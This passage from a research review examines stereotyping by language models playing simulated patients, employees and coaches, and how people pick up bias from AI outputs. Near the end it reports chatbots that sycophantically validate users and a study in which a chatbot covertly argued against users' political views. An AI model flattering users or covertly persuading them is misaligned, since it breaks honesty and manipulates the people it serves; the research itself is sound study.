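The models reproduced some of the dialect's best-known features, including double negatives, "I been" for "I have been", and dropped sounds, as in "feelin'". They almost never used dialect words such as "finna" ("about to"). They also produced no questions in dialect word order, but that may be because patients in these interviews rarely ask questions. When the researchers prompted GPT-4's patient for questions, it asked, "what you think this chest pain be about?"

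Both models also added slang that wasn't on the list. They used "doc" for "doctor" 167 times in 216 answers, and "naw" or "nah" 39 times. These words are common in casual American speech generally, so they make the patient sound informal without making the dialect more accurate.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the models have a built-in stereotype of African American speech. Their best evidence is that GPT-4 dropped sounds about twice as often when the prompt mentioned African Americans as when it only listed the 37 features, which included dropped sounds. The extra slang is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 used nearly as much of it with the list alone. The researchers also asked for the dialect explicitly in the prompt, so the study can't show what a model does when told only that a patient is African American.

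The researchers also didn't compare the answers with recordings of real patients, so we can't tell from this study whether eight features per answer is too many. Real speakers adjust to their listener, and someone who uses the dialect at home may use little of it with a doctor. The zeros in the table show another problem. When the prompt doesn't mention dialect, every patient speaks standard English, so trainees get no practice in understanding anyone else.

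An identity label can change the subject of a conversation as well as its wording. Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) studied this in *Unequal Voices*, using labels such as "gay man", "trans woman", "straight man" and plain "man". The 2026 revision of their paper covers four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5. The models played patients, employees, tenants, students and friends. In other runs, they played the doctor, supervisor, landlord or professor in the conversation. The prompts were deliberately vague. For example, a patient's conversation with the doctor began with just "Hi".

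Conversations involving queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or medical transition, while those involving other patients covered a wider range of complaints. Some real doctors make the same mistake and question transgender patients about gender when they come in with an unrelated problem, which researchers call trans broken arm syndrome. In Llama 3.3's workplace conversations, the most typical words included "identity", "diversity" and "inclusive" for queer employees, and "software", "specifications" and "deliverable" for employees labelled straight or cisgender. A manager practising with a queer persona like this would rehearse talking about identity, even if the real meeting was about a late report.

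Readers could often see the difference. The researchers removed all identity terms from a sample of conversations between friends and asked LGBTQ raters whether the person portrayed was queer. They estimated from the ratings that 38% of Gemma 3's texts about queer people and 74% of Llama 3.3's still revealed that the person was queer. One Gemma persona, a gay man asked about his holiday plans, complained about an aunt who had called his boyfriend "just a friend". The same model's cisgender man talked about a small gathering with his ageing parents. A real person could believably give either answer, and the stereotype lies in how often the gay man's answers are about being gay.

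Vague prompts probably made the effect larger. When a prompt gives no symptoms, the model has little besides the patient's label to work with, whereas a prompt that specifies a broken arm leaves less room for a conversation about hormones. But trainees who write their own scenarios may well be just as vague. Some real transgender patients also see a doctor about hormones, and the study has no real consultations to show how often.

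The label mattered less when the subject was a letter of recommendation, where the topics were similar for queer and other students. This suggests that models can mention an identity without making it the main subject. Even so, "resilience" was among the words most typical of Gemma's texts about queer students, as it was for Black personas in earlier research.

### Partners who are too easy to talk to

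Simulated people can also be too polite and cooperative. Developers train models to be helpful, and that training may still show when a model plays an uncooperative patient. In the CommCoach study, several managers asked for a more difficult employee, which hints at this problem.

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with actors who play patients for medical training. They took transcripts of 21 consultations about breathing problems and gave each model the doctor's lines one at a time, so that the models answered the same questions as the actors.

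All ten models stayed closer to the doctor's last remark than the actors did. On one measure of similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1, the actors averaged 0.60 and the models between 0.67 and 0.73. The actors also used more fillers and hesitations, 1.12 per turn against 0.48 to 0.96 for the models. Several models talked far too much. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 words per turn and the actors 13, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was close to the actors.

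These measures suggest that the models made the doctor's job easier, but they don't capture politeness directly, because a rude answer can be fluent and to the point. A real patient may wander off the subject or mention the important symptom last, and a student who practises only with orderly patients won't learn to deal with that.

Such partners can hide differences between groups as well as between individuals. Jia and Qi cite a survey of 500 Chinese and 500 British patients in which the Chinese patients reported expressing less emotion and taking less part in decisions. If a model makes every patient open and forthcoming, students in Shanghai will get little practice at drawing out a reserved one. The opposite error is to make every Chinese patient reserved, which turns an average difference into a stereotype.

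Personas may also be more polite for some groups than for others, as Ministral's unusually mild White persona suggests. If that persona is as mild in conversation as in its questionnaire answers, trainees would find White partners unrealistically easy to deal with, and everyone else would seem difficult by comparison. A test that looks only for hostile Black or Hispanic personas could miss this, because those personas might behave realistically.

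Developers can deliberately make simulated partners more difficult. Jia and Qi's prototype offers preset patient types, including anxious, challenging and angry, and its prompts contain rules for how the patient's mood responds to the student. This could stop simulated patients from being too polite, but it doesn't settle which patients are portrayed as angry. A teacher who chooses the angry type mainly for young men builds a stereotype into the course, however well the model plays each patient.

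### When the coach's advice depends on the learner

A coach agent comments on a learner's work, much as a teacher comments on an essay. Research on automated essay feedback is therefore useful here, although it involves school pupils rather than managers or medical students.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models) comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14. The models received each essay several times with the same instructions, except for an added sentence such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". Any consistent difference in the feedback therefore came from that sentence.

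The researchers then looked for marked words in the feedback to each group of students:

- Black students got more praise, with words such as "great" and "powerful", and fewer comments on evidence, claims and grammar than White students. GPT-3.5 suggested that community service could empower one of them and their peers "as young Black leaders".
- Hispanic students got more corrections of their English, along with references to culture and family.
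- Asian students got more about respect and academic language. GPT-4o told one to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail".
- Girls got more affection, such as "I love your confidence", while boys got more about evidence and reasoning.
- Students with a learning disability got encouragement and advice to write shorter, simpler sentences.

Some of this could be good teaching. A pupil who is still learning English may need help with grammar, and the instructions were to give feedback that would "best address the student's needs". But that doesn't justify telling a pupil to capitalise a letter out of self-respect. The extra praise is also a problem, because a pupil who hears only that an essay is powerful doesn't find out that its second claim has no evidence. Research has found the same problem in human teachers. White teachers in particular tend to overpraise minority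 students and hold back criticism, partly for fear of appearing racist.

To measure the size of the effect, Tan and colleagues took the 20 words most typical of feedback to Black students. These made up 1.0% of the words they counted when the prompt did not describe the student, 1.4% when it described the student as White and 2.9% when it described the student as Black. Some of the increase was inevitable because they had picked the words from the same feedback. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

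Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models for gender bias, including the newer GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment they changed the gendered words in 600 essays, for example from "he" to "she". They converted the models' feedback on the original and altered essays into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart the two sets of feedback were. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by a small to medium amount, but the reverse change had no clear effect on any of them.

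Gender bias may not fully explain this asymmetry. One of the essay topics was the Seagoing Cowboys, a real relief programme after the Second World War, and the swap turned them into "Seagoing Cowgirls". A model might reasonably respond differently to an essay about a programme that never existed.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues kept the essays the same but described the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed one. This shifted the feedback from GPT-5 mini slightly (d = 0.20), GPT-4o mini more (d = 0.62) and the small Llama 3 model a great deal (d = 1.19). Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no detectable difference.

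The researchers also read samples of the feedback to judge whether the shift in meaning was for the worse. They concluded that boys got more suggestions they were free to ignore, such as "You could have used", and girls got more orders, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". The phrase counts give this conclusion little support. In GPT-4o mini's feedback, phrases that left the choice to the student appeared 28 times per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. A bias against girls wouldn't explain why Alex's figure was the lowest.

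The two studies provide good evidence that a stated trait can change a model's advice. The evidence that it makes the advice worse is stronger for race and disability than for gender. Most of the models are from 2024 or earlier. The results for Gemini and DeepSeek suggest that the effect of an explicit gender label is avoidable.

### Why slanted advice might teach more than a slanted partner

In both feedback studies, the trait belonged to the learner. The equivalent in a practice tool would be a coach agent that is told the manager is a woman and praises her warmth instead of telling her that she never got to the point. The feared harm to employees, however, involves the age or ethnicity of the person the manager is talking to. A coach agent may well be given this information too, as CommCoach's was when a manager included an age in the scenario. Neither feedback study tested whether advice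 changes with the conversation partner's traits.

If the coach's feedback does contain stereotypes, it could teach them more directly than the simulated partner does. This is an inference, and neither feedback study measured what learners took away from the advice. A manager practising with Denise has to draw the link between her age and her trouble with the app. A coach agent can state that link outright: "Older employees need new software explained step by step." The advice also comes from the part of the tool that is meant to teach good practice.

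The simulated partner may then seem to confirm the coach's advice. In CommCoach, the same model played both roles. If such a model associates age with confusion, it will play Denise as baffled by the app, recommend a slower explanation as the coach, and then play Denise as grateful for it. Scores could add to the pressure on students. In Jia and Qi's prototype, a separate agent scores the finished conversation against a standard checklist of communication skills, so a student who wants a good mark has a reason to do whatever that agent rewards.

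However, advice that names the group is easier to catch. A manager who never notices that every older persona is bad with apps may still object to a sentence about "older employees", and a developer can search the coach's output for such sentences. Advice that doesn't name the group is harder to spot, because a line like "Slow down and check that she follows" is sensible when one employee is confused and becomes a stereotype only if the coach gives it whenever the employee is over 50.

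## Do people treat an AI partner differently because of its label?

A trainee reads that Denise is 58 before she has typed a word, and that label alone may change how they treat her. This is part of the third link of the chain, in which the trainee responds to the partner's label and behaviour. To study the label by itself, researchers change only the description of an AI partner. The clearest experiments are about gender.

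### A game against labelled partners

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the UK play the Prisoner's Dilemma online for money. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each scores 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 100 and the cooperator gets the lowest score, which is 0 in the version used in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*.

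With these scores, defecting always pays better. If p is the probability that the partner cooperates, a player can expect to score

- 70p by cooperating
- 100p + 30(1 − p) = 70p + 30 by defecting

A player who cares only about points should therefore defect, whatever they think of the partner. In practice, people cooperate about half the time, mostly when they expect the partner to cooperate too.

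The choice alone doesn't show why someone defected, so participants also predicted each partner's choice. A participant who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner. One who defects while expecting the partner to defect may be acting from distrust, although a selfish player would make the same choice.

Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner. The first two partners had no gender label, and the other eight covered every combination of human or AI with female, male, non-binary or no gender. The instructions said that each bot had learned the game from people and other bots, and then had to say which gender it identified with. In fact, software simulated every partner and picked its moves at random, so participants had only the labels to guide them.

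| Partner's gender label | Cooperated with human partner | Cooperated with AI partner | Expected partner to cooperate | Exploited partner when expecting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 73% | 28% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 40% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 66% | 34% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 61% | 31% |

The last two columns combine human and AI partners and are calculated from counts that Bazazi and colleagues published with a 2024 version of the paper.

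Both women and men cooperated more with AI partners labelled female than with those labelled male. Women cooperated with 61% of the female-labelled AI partners and 44% of the male-labelled ones, and men with 48% and 36%. The pattern was similar for partners labelled human. Participants cooperated with 62.2% of female-labelled partners when they were also labelled human and 55.0% when they were labelled AI. This was the only significant difference in four comparisons between human and AI partners, and it was only just significant, so it may be due to chance.

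### Expecting more of women

Bazazi and colleagues conclude that people exploit female-labelled AI and distrust male-labelled AI, as they do with human partners. Exploitation accounted for 49% of participants' defections against female partners, human or AI, compared with 18% against male partners. The share was highest for female-labelled AI.

These are shares of defections, however, so they depend on how often participants trusted the partner. Participants expected 73% of female partners to cooperate but only 40% of male ones, so they had far fewer chances to exploit a male partner they trusted. When they expected cooperation, they exploited 28% of partners of either sex. The gender label seems to have changed what people expected of a partner much more than their willingness to exploit one. Since these figures combine human and AI partners, they can't rule out that participants were especially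 willing to exploit female AI partners.

Over all ten rounds, participants expected cooperation slightly more often from AI partners (63%) than from human ones (58%). But among the partners they expected to cooperate, they exploited 33% of the AIs and 25% of the humans. This may be because people feel less guilty about exploiting an AI.

Participants also overestimated how much women and men differ in cooperation, much like the language models that exaggerate group differences. The women in the study cooperated in about 52% of rounds and the men in about 45%, a gap of 7 points, but participants expected a gap of 33 points between female and male partners. Bazazi and colleagues also cite a review of 272 earlier studies that found no significant overall difference in how often women and men cooperate.

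This game differs from a practice conversation because participants chose between two buttons and the partner could not reply. Participants also saw eight labels in quick succession, which may have led them to think that gender was supposed to matter. The effect of the AI label also varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans (36% against 49%), but people in Japan cooperated with both at almost the same rate (42% and 41%).

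What a partner says can outweigh the AI label. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants knew which partners were machines and exchanged messages with each partner before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair-minded AI agents about as often as with people, but less often with agents that were selfish or always cooperated. The experiment didn't test gender labels, but a trainee may likewise pay less attention to Denise's age once she has said something.

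### When the label makes no difference

Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, tested gender labels in a setting closer to work. In their first experiment, 1,157 people solved an online puzzle in teams. An AI manager would supposedly award a £0.50 bonus to the best player, but the choice was random. A short text referred to the manager as "she", "he" or "the manager", and described the manager as either a confident problem-solver or someone who struggles with complex problems and prefers guidance. After the bonus decision, participants rated the manager on six scales, including fairness, trustworthiness and competence.

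The manager's gender made no significant difference to any of the ratings. Winning the bonus affected the ratings most, and the description of the manager's competence mattered mainly to people who didn't win. The sample was not obviously too small to detect a gender effect. The differences between female, male and genderless AI partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a Cohen's f (a standard measure of effect size) of about 0.12, and this experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

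In a second experiment with 1,348 people, the manager had a face instead of a description. Now, mainly when participants had won the bonus, they rated managers who looked feminine to them as more trustworthy and competent than those who looked masculine. The effect was small, with perceived gender accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The researchers grouped the faces by how feminine or masculine each participant found them, rather than by the gender they had designed, so participants may have seen a face as more feminine because they liked the manager.

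Han and colleagues conclude that text-only exchanges often don't activate gender stereotypes, but faces do. Their own first experiment is better evidence for this than the 2022 paper by Bastiansen, Kroon and Araujo that they cite in support. They also use that paper to support the claim that people see female-coded systems as warmer and less competent.

Other research suggests that gender cues can matter in text. Pfeuffer, Benlian and colleagues (2019) found that people rated a chatbot with female cues as more competent in mathematics and finance than one with male cues, the opposite of the usual stereotype. In *Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence*, people found female chatbots more sociable, which made the chatbots seem more like someone real.

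The absence of a face can't fully explain why Han and colleagues found no effect in text, because the partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma had no faces either, only a written label and an icon. A more likely explanation is that participants in the manager experiment had more information. They had read about the manager's abilities and knew whether they had won, while players in the game had to act on the label alone, before the partner had done anything. But this may not be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same puzzle, by Cui and Yasseri, in which people judged female AI managers more harshly after an unfavourable decision.

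If this explanation is right, Denise's label should influence how the manager opens the conversation more than how the manager talks after she replies. Neither experiment tested this, because no participants talked with the AI.

Studies of older chatbots show people talking differently to female and male characters. A review, *The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning*, describes two by De Angeli and Brahnam. In one, users sent a female character violent sexual propositions and rape threats, while a male character received only a few propositions, none violent. In the other, which included Black, White, child and "old" characters, the female ones drew more sexual talk, swearing and comments on their looks. The studies show that a character's gender can affect a whole conversation, though few managers would write such messages in a training tool their employer provides.

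Many training tools also add a voice or a picture, which may make gender harder to ignore. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender* cites evidence that a voice triggers gender stereotypes even when people know the AI is meant to be gender-neutral. Gaskell's blog post *Should Chatbots Have A Gender (And What Happens When They Do)?* describes research at Johns Hopkins University in which men interrupted voice assistants more often when the assistant had a female persona.

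Users may assign a gender to an AI partner even when none is given. In *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (2023), people tended to see ChatGPT as male, but they tended to see it as female when the researchers highlighted abilities such as giving emotional support. Similarly, a trainee may assume that an employee called Taylor is a man or a woman depending on whether Taylor is angry or in tears.

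### How an expectation can seem to prove itself

A label that affects only the trainee's first message may still influence the rest of the conversation, because the partner responds to that message. In a 1977 experiment, Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid paired 51 men with 51 women they had never met, all students, and had each pair talk by telephone. Each man first saw a photograph of an attractive or unattractive woman and believed it showed his partner. It showed someone else, and the women didn't know about the photographs.

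Judges then listened to the women's side of the recordings without knowing which photograph the man had seen. They rated the women as friendlier, more likeable and more sociable when their partners believed they were attractive. Other judges, who heard only the men, found that those who expected an attractive partner were warmer and more outgoing. The men's expectations had changed how they talked, and the women had responded in kind, an effect psychologists call behavioural confirmation.

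Self-fulfilling prophecies can also occur in job interviews. In *The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* (1974), Word, Zanna and Cooper observed that white interviewers kept more distance from Black applicants than from white ones, made more speech errors with them and ended their interviews sooner. They then trained interviewers to treat white applicants in one of these two ways. Applicants who got the colder treatment performed worse, seemed more nervous and rated the interviewer as less friendly.

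FORRT's *Pretty Privilege* describes Andersen and Bem's 1981 replication of the telephone experiment, in which the effect depended on who held the expectation. Among androgynous participants, whose personalities combined traditionally masculine and feminine traits, the men did not favour the supposedly attractive partners and the women favoured the supposedly unattractive ones. Psychologists also disagree about how much behavioural confirmation matters outside the laboratory. Some argue that people's expectations are usually fairly accurate, mainly because they reflect reality rather than shape it.

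### A partner that follows the user's lead

A language model may confirm a trainee's expectations more readily than a person would. With Denise, it could happen like this:

1. The manager assumes that a woman of 58 will struggle with the scheduling app and writes, "These apps are confusing, I know. Can someone at home help you with it?"
2. The model's reply has to follow on from this message, so "My daughter had to show me" becomes more likely than it would have been after a neutral question.
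3. Denise's reply becomes part of the conversation too, so the model tends to keep her later answers consistent with it.
4. The manager sees a woman of 58 who can't use the app, and feels that the assumption was right.

A real employee knows whether she can use the app, and has good reason to correct a manager who thinks she can't. The model has no information about Denise beyond the persona prompt and the conversation. If neither describes her skills, the manager's message may be the strongest clue to them.

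Other work makes the second and third steps more plausible. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) argues that when a user proposes a hypothesis early, the chatbot may increasingly treat it as true, because many models tend to stay consistent with what has already been said. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) describes chatbots that validate what users offer at every stage, following a "yes, and yes" principle. In the comparison with actors who play patients, the models' replies stayed closer to the doctor's last remark than the actors' did.

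None of this shows that a model will confirm an expectation about a demographic group. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* is a conceptual paper, and the case studies in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* involve chatbots acting as friends, lovers and assistants rather than as employees in a training exercise. A model might also confirm expectations less than a person does. In a typed conversation, it can't hear coldness or warmth in someone's voice, which probably mattered on the telephone. A persona prompt can also specify facts about Denise, such as ten years of experience with scheduling software, or tell the model to object when someone talks down to her.

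In an ordinary training tool, the model and the trainee both get the label, so it is hard to tell which introduced the stereotype. A direct test could copy the telephone experiment. Researchers would tell some trainees that the simulated employee is 30 and others that she is 58, but give the model no age. Judges would read only the employee's lines, with any mention of age removed. If she seemed less competent when the trainee believed she was 58, the difference would have to come from the trainees' messages. Running the same test with human actors, who also wouldn't be told the age, would show whether models confirm expectations more readily than people do.

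Trainees can also confirm an expectation without changing the partner's behaviour, which Darley and Gross (1983) distinguish from behavioural confirmation. In their experiment, one group of students watched a video of a schoolgirl getting some test questions right and others wrong. Those who believed she came from a wealthy background rated her ability higher than those who believed she was poor, although they had all seen the same test. Students who saw only her background rated her ability about the same whether it was wealthy or poor. Students seemed reluctant to judge her on her background alone, but those who saw the test could interpret it to fit their expectations.

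A simulated partner could therefore say the same thing under every label and still leave trainees with a stereotype. When a persona asks where to click, the manager may blame her age if she is 58 but blame the app if she is 30.

### Which partners people choose

People's expectations may also affect which persona they create. In *How Can I Help You?*, Pinelli, Sarda and Bry asked people what a chatbot with no stated gender should be like in different situations. Participants thought it should be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. They also thought it should be slightly more competent in the male situations, with an average rating of 4.62, compared with 4.46 in the female ones. There was no overall difference for warmth.

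These are opinions about what suits a situation, and people may choose differently when given actual options. Han and colleagues cite research by Claudy and others in which letting users select an AI's gender led some to go against the stereotype, particularly women choosing an agent for a male-dominated field. According to Fast Company Middle East, research by Sylvie Borau, a marketing professor in Toulouse, suggests that people online prefer bots presented as women to those presented as men, and find them more human.

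None of these findings measures how often people pick particular traits in a training tool or a companion app, and their choices are likely to differ between the two. People setting up a companion probably want pleasant company, while those preparing for a hard conversation may want the opposite, as did the CommCoach managers who asked for a more difficult employee. A general preference for female bots is therefore weak evidence of whom managers would choose to practise on. They may pick the kind of person they find hardest to deal with, or copy the age and gender of the employee they are about to meet.

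## Can using a biased AI make a person's own judgements more biased?

If several simulated older workers in a row struggle with the scheduling app, a manager may start to expect less of older workers in general. This would belong to the fourth link of the chain, in which a response becomes a habit, because the manager would have to learn the expectation from the AI and keep applying it without the AI's help. Experiments have shown that people can pick up a bias from an AI, but in nearly all of them the AI gave answers, advice or pictures rather than playing a person.

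### Learning to see more sadness

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) gives the most detailed evidence, from a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first experiment, participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Each face was a computer-made blend of a sad and a happy expression, so the researchers knew the right answer. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

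Fifty people judged 100 sets of faces each and answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. The bias grew because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't reliably predict a person's answer, the program makes the fewest errors by choosing the more common one. The researchers checked this by training the program on two artificial datasets, both tilted towards "more sad" by 3 percentage points. The program's bias was also 3 points when the answers were otherwise correct, but it classified every set of faces as more sad when they were otherwise random. A language model given little information about a persona except its age may exaggerate stereotypes for a similar reason.

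Another 50 people worked with the AI trained on real answers. They judged 150 sets alone and then 300 more in six blocks. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched 33% of the time.

The more important measure is their first answer, which they gave before seeing the AI's answer to that set and so couldn't have copied from it. When they worked alone, 49.9% of their answers were "more sad". With the AI, the average was 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They had learned to see more sadness in the faces, or at least to report more of it.

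### Does the bias have to come from an AI?

The researchers repeated the experiment with other people's answers in place of the AI's. In two further versions they swapped the labels, so some participants believed the AI's answers came from a person and others believed people's answers came from an AI. Each version had 50 participants.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in their own "more sad" answers | How often they switched when the source disagreed |
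|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points, too small to tell apart from zero | 11% |

The label had a large effect on whether participants changed their answers. When they thought they were disagreeing with an AI, they switched about a third of the time, regardless of the actual source. Their first answers depended on both the label and the source, and shifted most when the answers they saw came from an AI and were labelled as an AI's.

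The last row doesn't rule out people picking up biases from each other. The AI influenced participants more partly because its answers were much more biased, with 65% "more sad" against about 55% for the human answers. The human answers also came from 50 different people, so they were probably less consistent. Participants who believed that the AI's answers came from another person still became more biased, so a manager could presumably learn a bias from a prejudiced colleague in the same way.

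The label may influence people partly by changing how they argue. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it pointless. This effect probably matters more for a coach agent than for a simulated employee, since trainees open the tool to argue with the employee.

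### Accurate algorithms and unnoticed influence

Glickman and Sharot's second experiment used a task with no existing human bias. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage of them were moving to the right. They did this alone and then with three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated the percentage by 25 points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants again gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.

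The 120 participants did 30 rounds alone, then 30 with each algorithm. Their own estimates rose by about 2 points when they worked with the biased one. In a follow-up, 50 other people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias increased from block to block, and their estimates ended up about 5 points too high on average, which means they had taken on about a fifth of the algorithm's error.

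The accurate algorithm made people more accurate, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points in the main experiment and by 3.6 points in a five-block follow-up. Trainees could also benefit from this kind of learning. If the simulated older workers vary as much as real ones do, practising with them might correct a manager's low expectations.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much each algorithm had influenced them, and they rated the accurate one as more influential than the biased one. The researchers calculated that both had shifted participants' answers by the same amount, so participants had underestimated the biased one's influence. This conclusion is less certain than the drift itself because it compares an increase in bias with a decrease in error, which are different quantities. One of the two methods of calculation also divides by participants' original bias, which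 averaged close to zero, so its ratios are unstable.

If the finding is right, interviewing trainees is a poor way to check for this harm, because a manager could honestly report that practising with Denise hadn't changed how they see older workers even if it had.

### Who looks like a financial manager?

The third experiment was about social groups. Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, to make 100 headshots of financial managers. Of these, 85 appeared to show White men, though men of all races make up 44% of financial managers in the United States.

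One hundred people then made 100 choices each. For each choice, they looked at six photographs, each of a person from a different group, and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then saw the AI pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, in 100 rounds. The other half saw fractals (abstract geometric patterns). Everyone then made another 100 choices.

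| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

Choices of White men rose by 5.8 points in the group that saw the AI pictures and fell by 1.1 points in the group that saw fractals. The difference of about 7 points is statistically significant but imprecise, because each group had only 50 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. Choices also shifted for no obvious reason, such as when the fractals group picked Black women 2.5 points more often the second time. The researchers replicated the main result in a follow-up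 with a slightly different task.

It isn't clear what participants learned. They may have come to associate White men with finance, taken the pictures as information about who has these jobs, or guessed what the researchers were looking for. They also only clicked on photographs, so the result doesn't show that they would treat a Black woman in a finance job differently.

Even so, this is the experiment most like a practice conversation. The pictures came with no statement about White men, so participants had to infer the pattern from examples, as a manager would from a series of simulated employees.

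### When the biased advice is on the screen

Shifts are larger when people can see an AI's recommendation as they decide. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes per job to pick three of five applicants to interview. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, as signalled by their names and club memberships. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Participants made their first selection without help and the next three with recommendations, which the researchers had written to have a set amount of bias.

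The results below are for well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner. Each shortlist of three qualified candidates had a majority from one group, so with no preference, each group would have the majority in 50% of shortlists.

| AI recommendations | Chance that most of the shortlist was White |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One White and one other candidate | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% |
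| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 25% |
| No White candidates | 9% |

The moderate bias in favour of White candidates was based on how three real models ranked the same kind of CVs. Participants followed it about as closely as the opposite bias, which suggests that they were deferring to the AI rather than using it as an excuse for their own prejudice. People who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted towards them in some conditions. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". But participants in her study followed the AI most of the time even when it recommended only one group.

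The design probably makes people look more compliant than they would be in a real hiring decision. The researchers matched the four qualified CVs for quality, so participants had no strong reason to prefer anyone, and following the AI was an easy way to break the tie. A recruiter who sees that one candidate has twice the experience may well overrule the AI.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect on first impressions. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose words to describe each stranger's character. On their own, they tended to choose stereotypically masculine words for men and feminine ones for women. They then repeated the task with different photographs and what they believed was an AI's analysis of each face.

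Participants stereotyped more than before when the analysis matched the gender stereotype, and their bias reversed when it contradicted the stereotype. But stereotypical advice had more influence. In the second experiment, where the advice consisted of single words, 46% of the bias in stereotypical advice passed into people's choices, compared with 29% for advice that contradicted the stereotype. Participants were especially reluctant to accept feminine descriptions of men. When GPT-3.5 turned the words into short character descriptions, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

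In both studies, the advice stayed on the screen while people decided, and nobody made a later decision without it. The studies therefore show that people follow biased advice, which is relevant to the third link of the chain, but not that they learn from it. The closest equivalent in a training tool is a coach agent's advice, which a manager may well follow during the session, whether or not it still affects them the next day.

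### Writing with a biased assistant

Some experiments have measured people's views after they stopped seeing the AI's suggestions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, with a total of 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a contested issue while an AI assistant offered sentence completions that the researchers had biased towards one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

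The views participants expressed in their writing moved towards the AI's side, which is unsurprising because the AI supplied some of the words. But their answers to a survey after the task also moved that way, and most participants were unaware of the bias. This result goes further than the hiring study's, because the survey asked for people's own opinions without offering suggestions.

A practice conversation also makes people write. In CommCoach, managers reworded messages after the coach agent criticised them, so they sometimes typed an approach they would not have chosen. Writing something may make it feel like one's own view. However, participants in the autocomplete study were stating opinions about a policy, while a manager who explains an app slowly to Denise doesn't state any opinion about older people. The study didn't test whether repeated behaviour of this kind changes beliefs.

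### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The largest test over a longer period found very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

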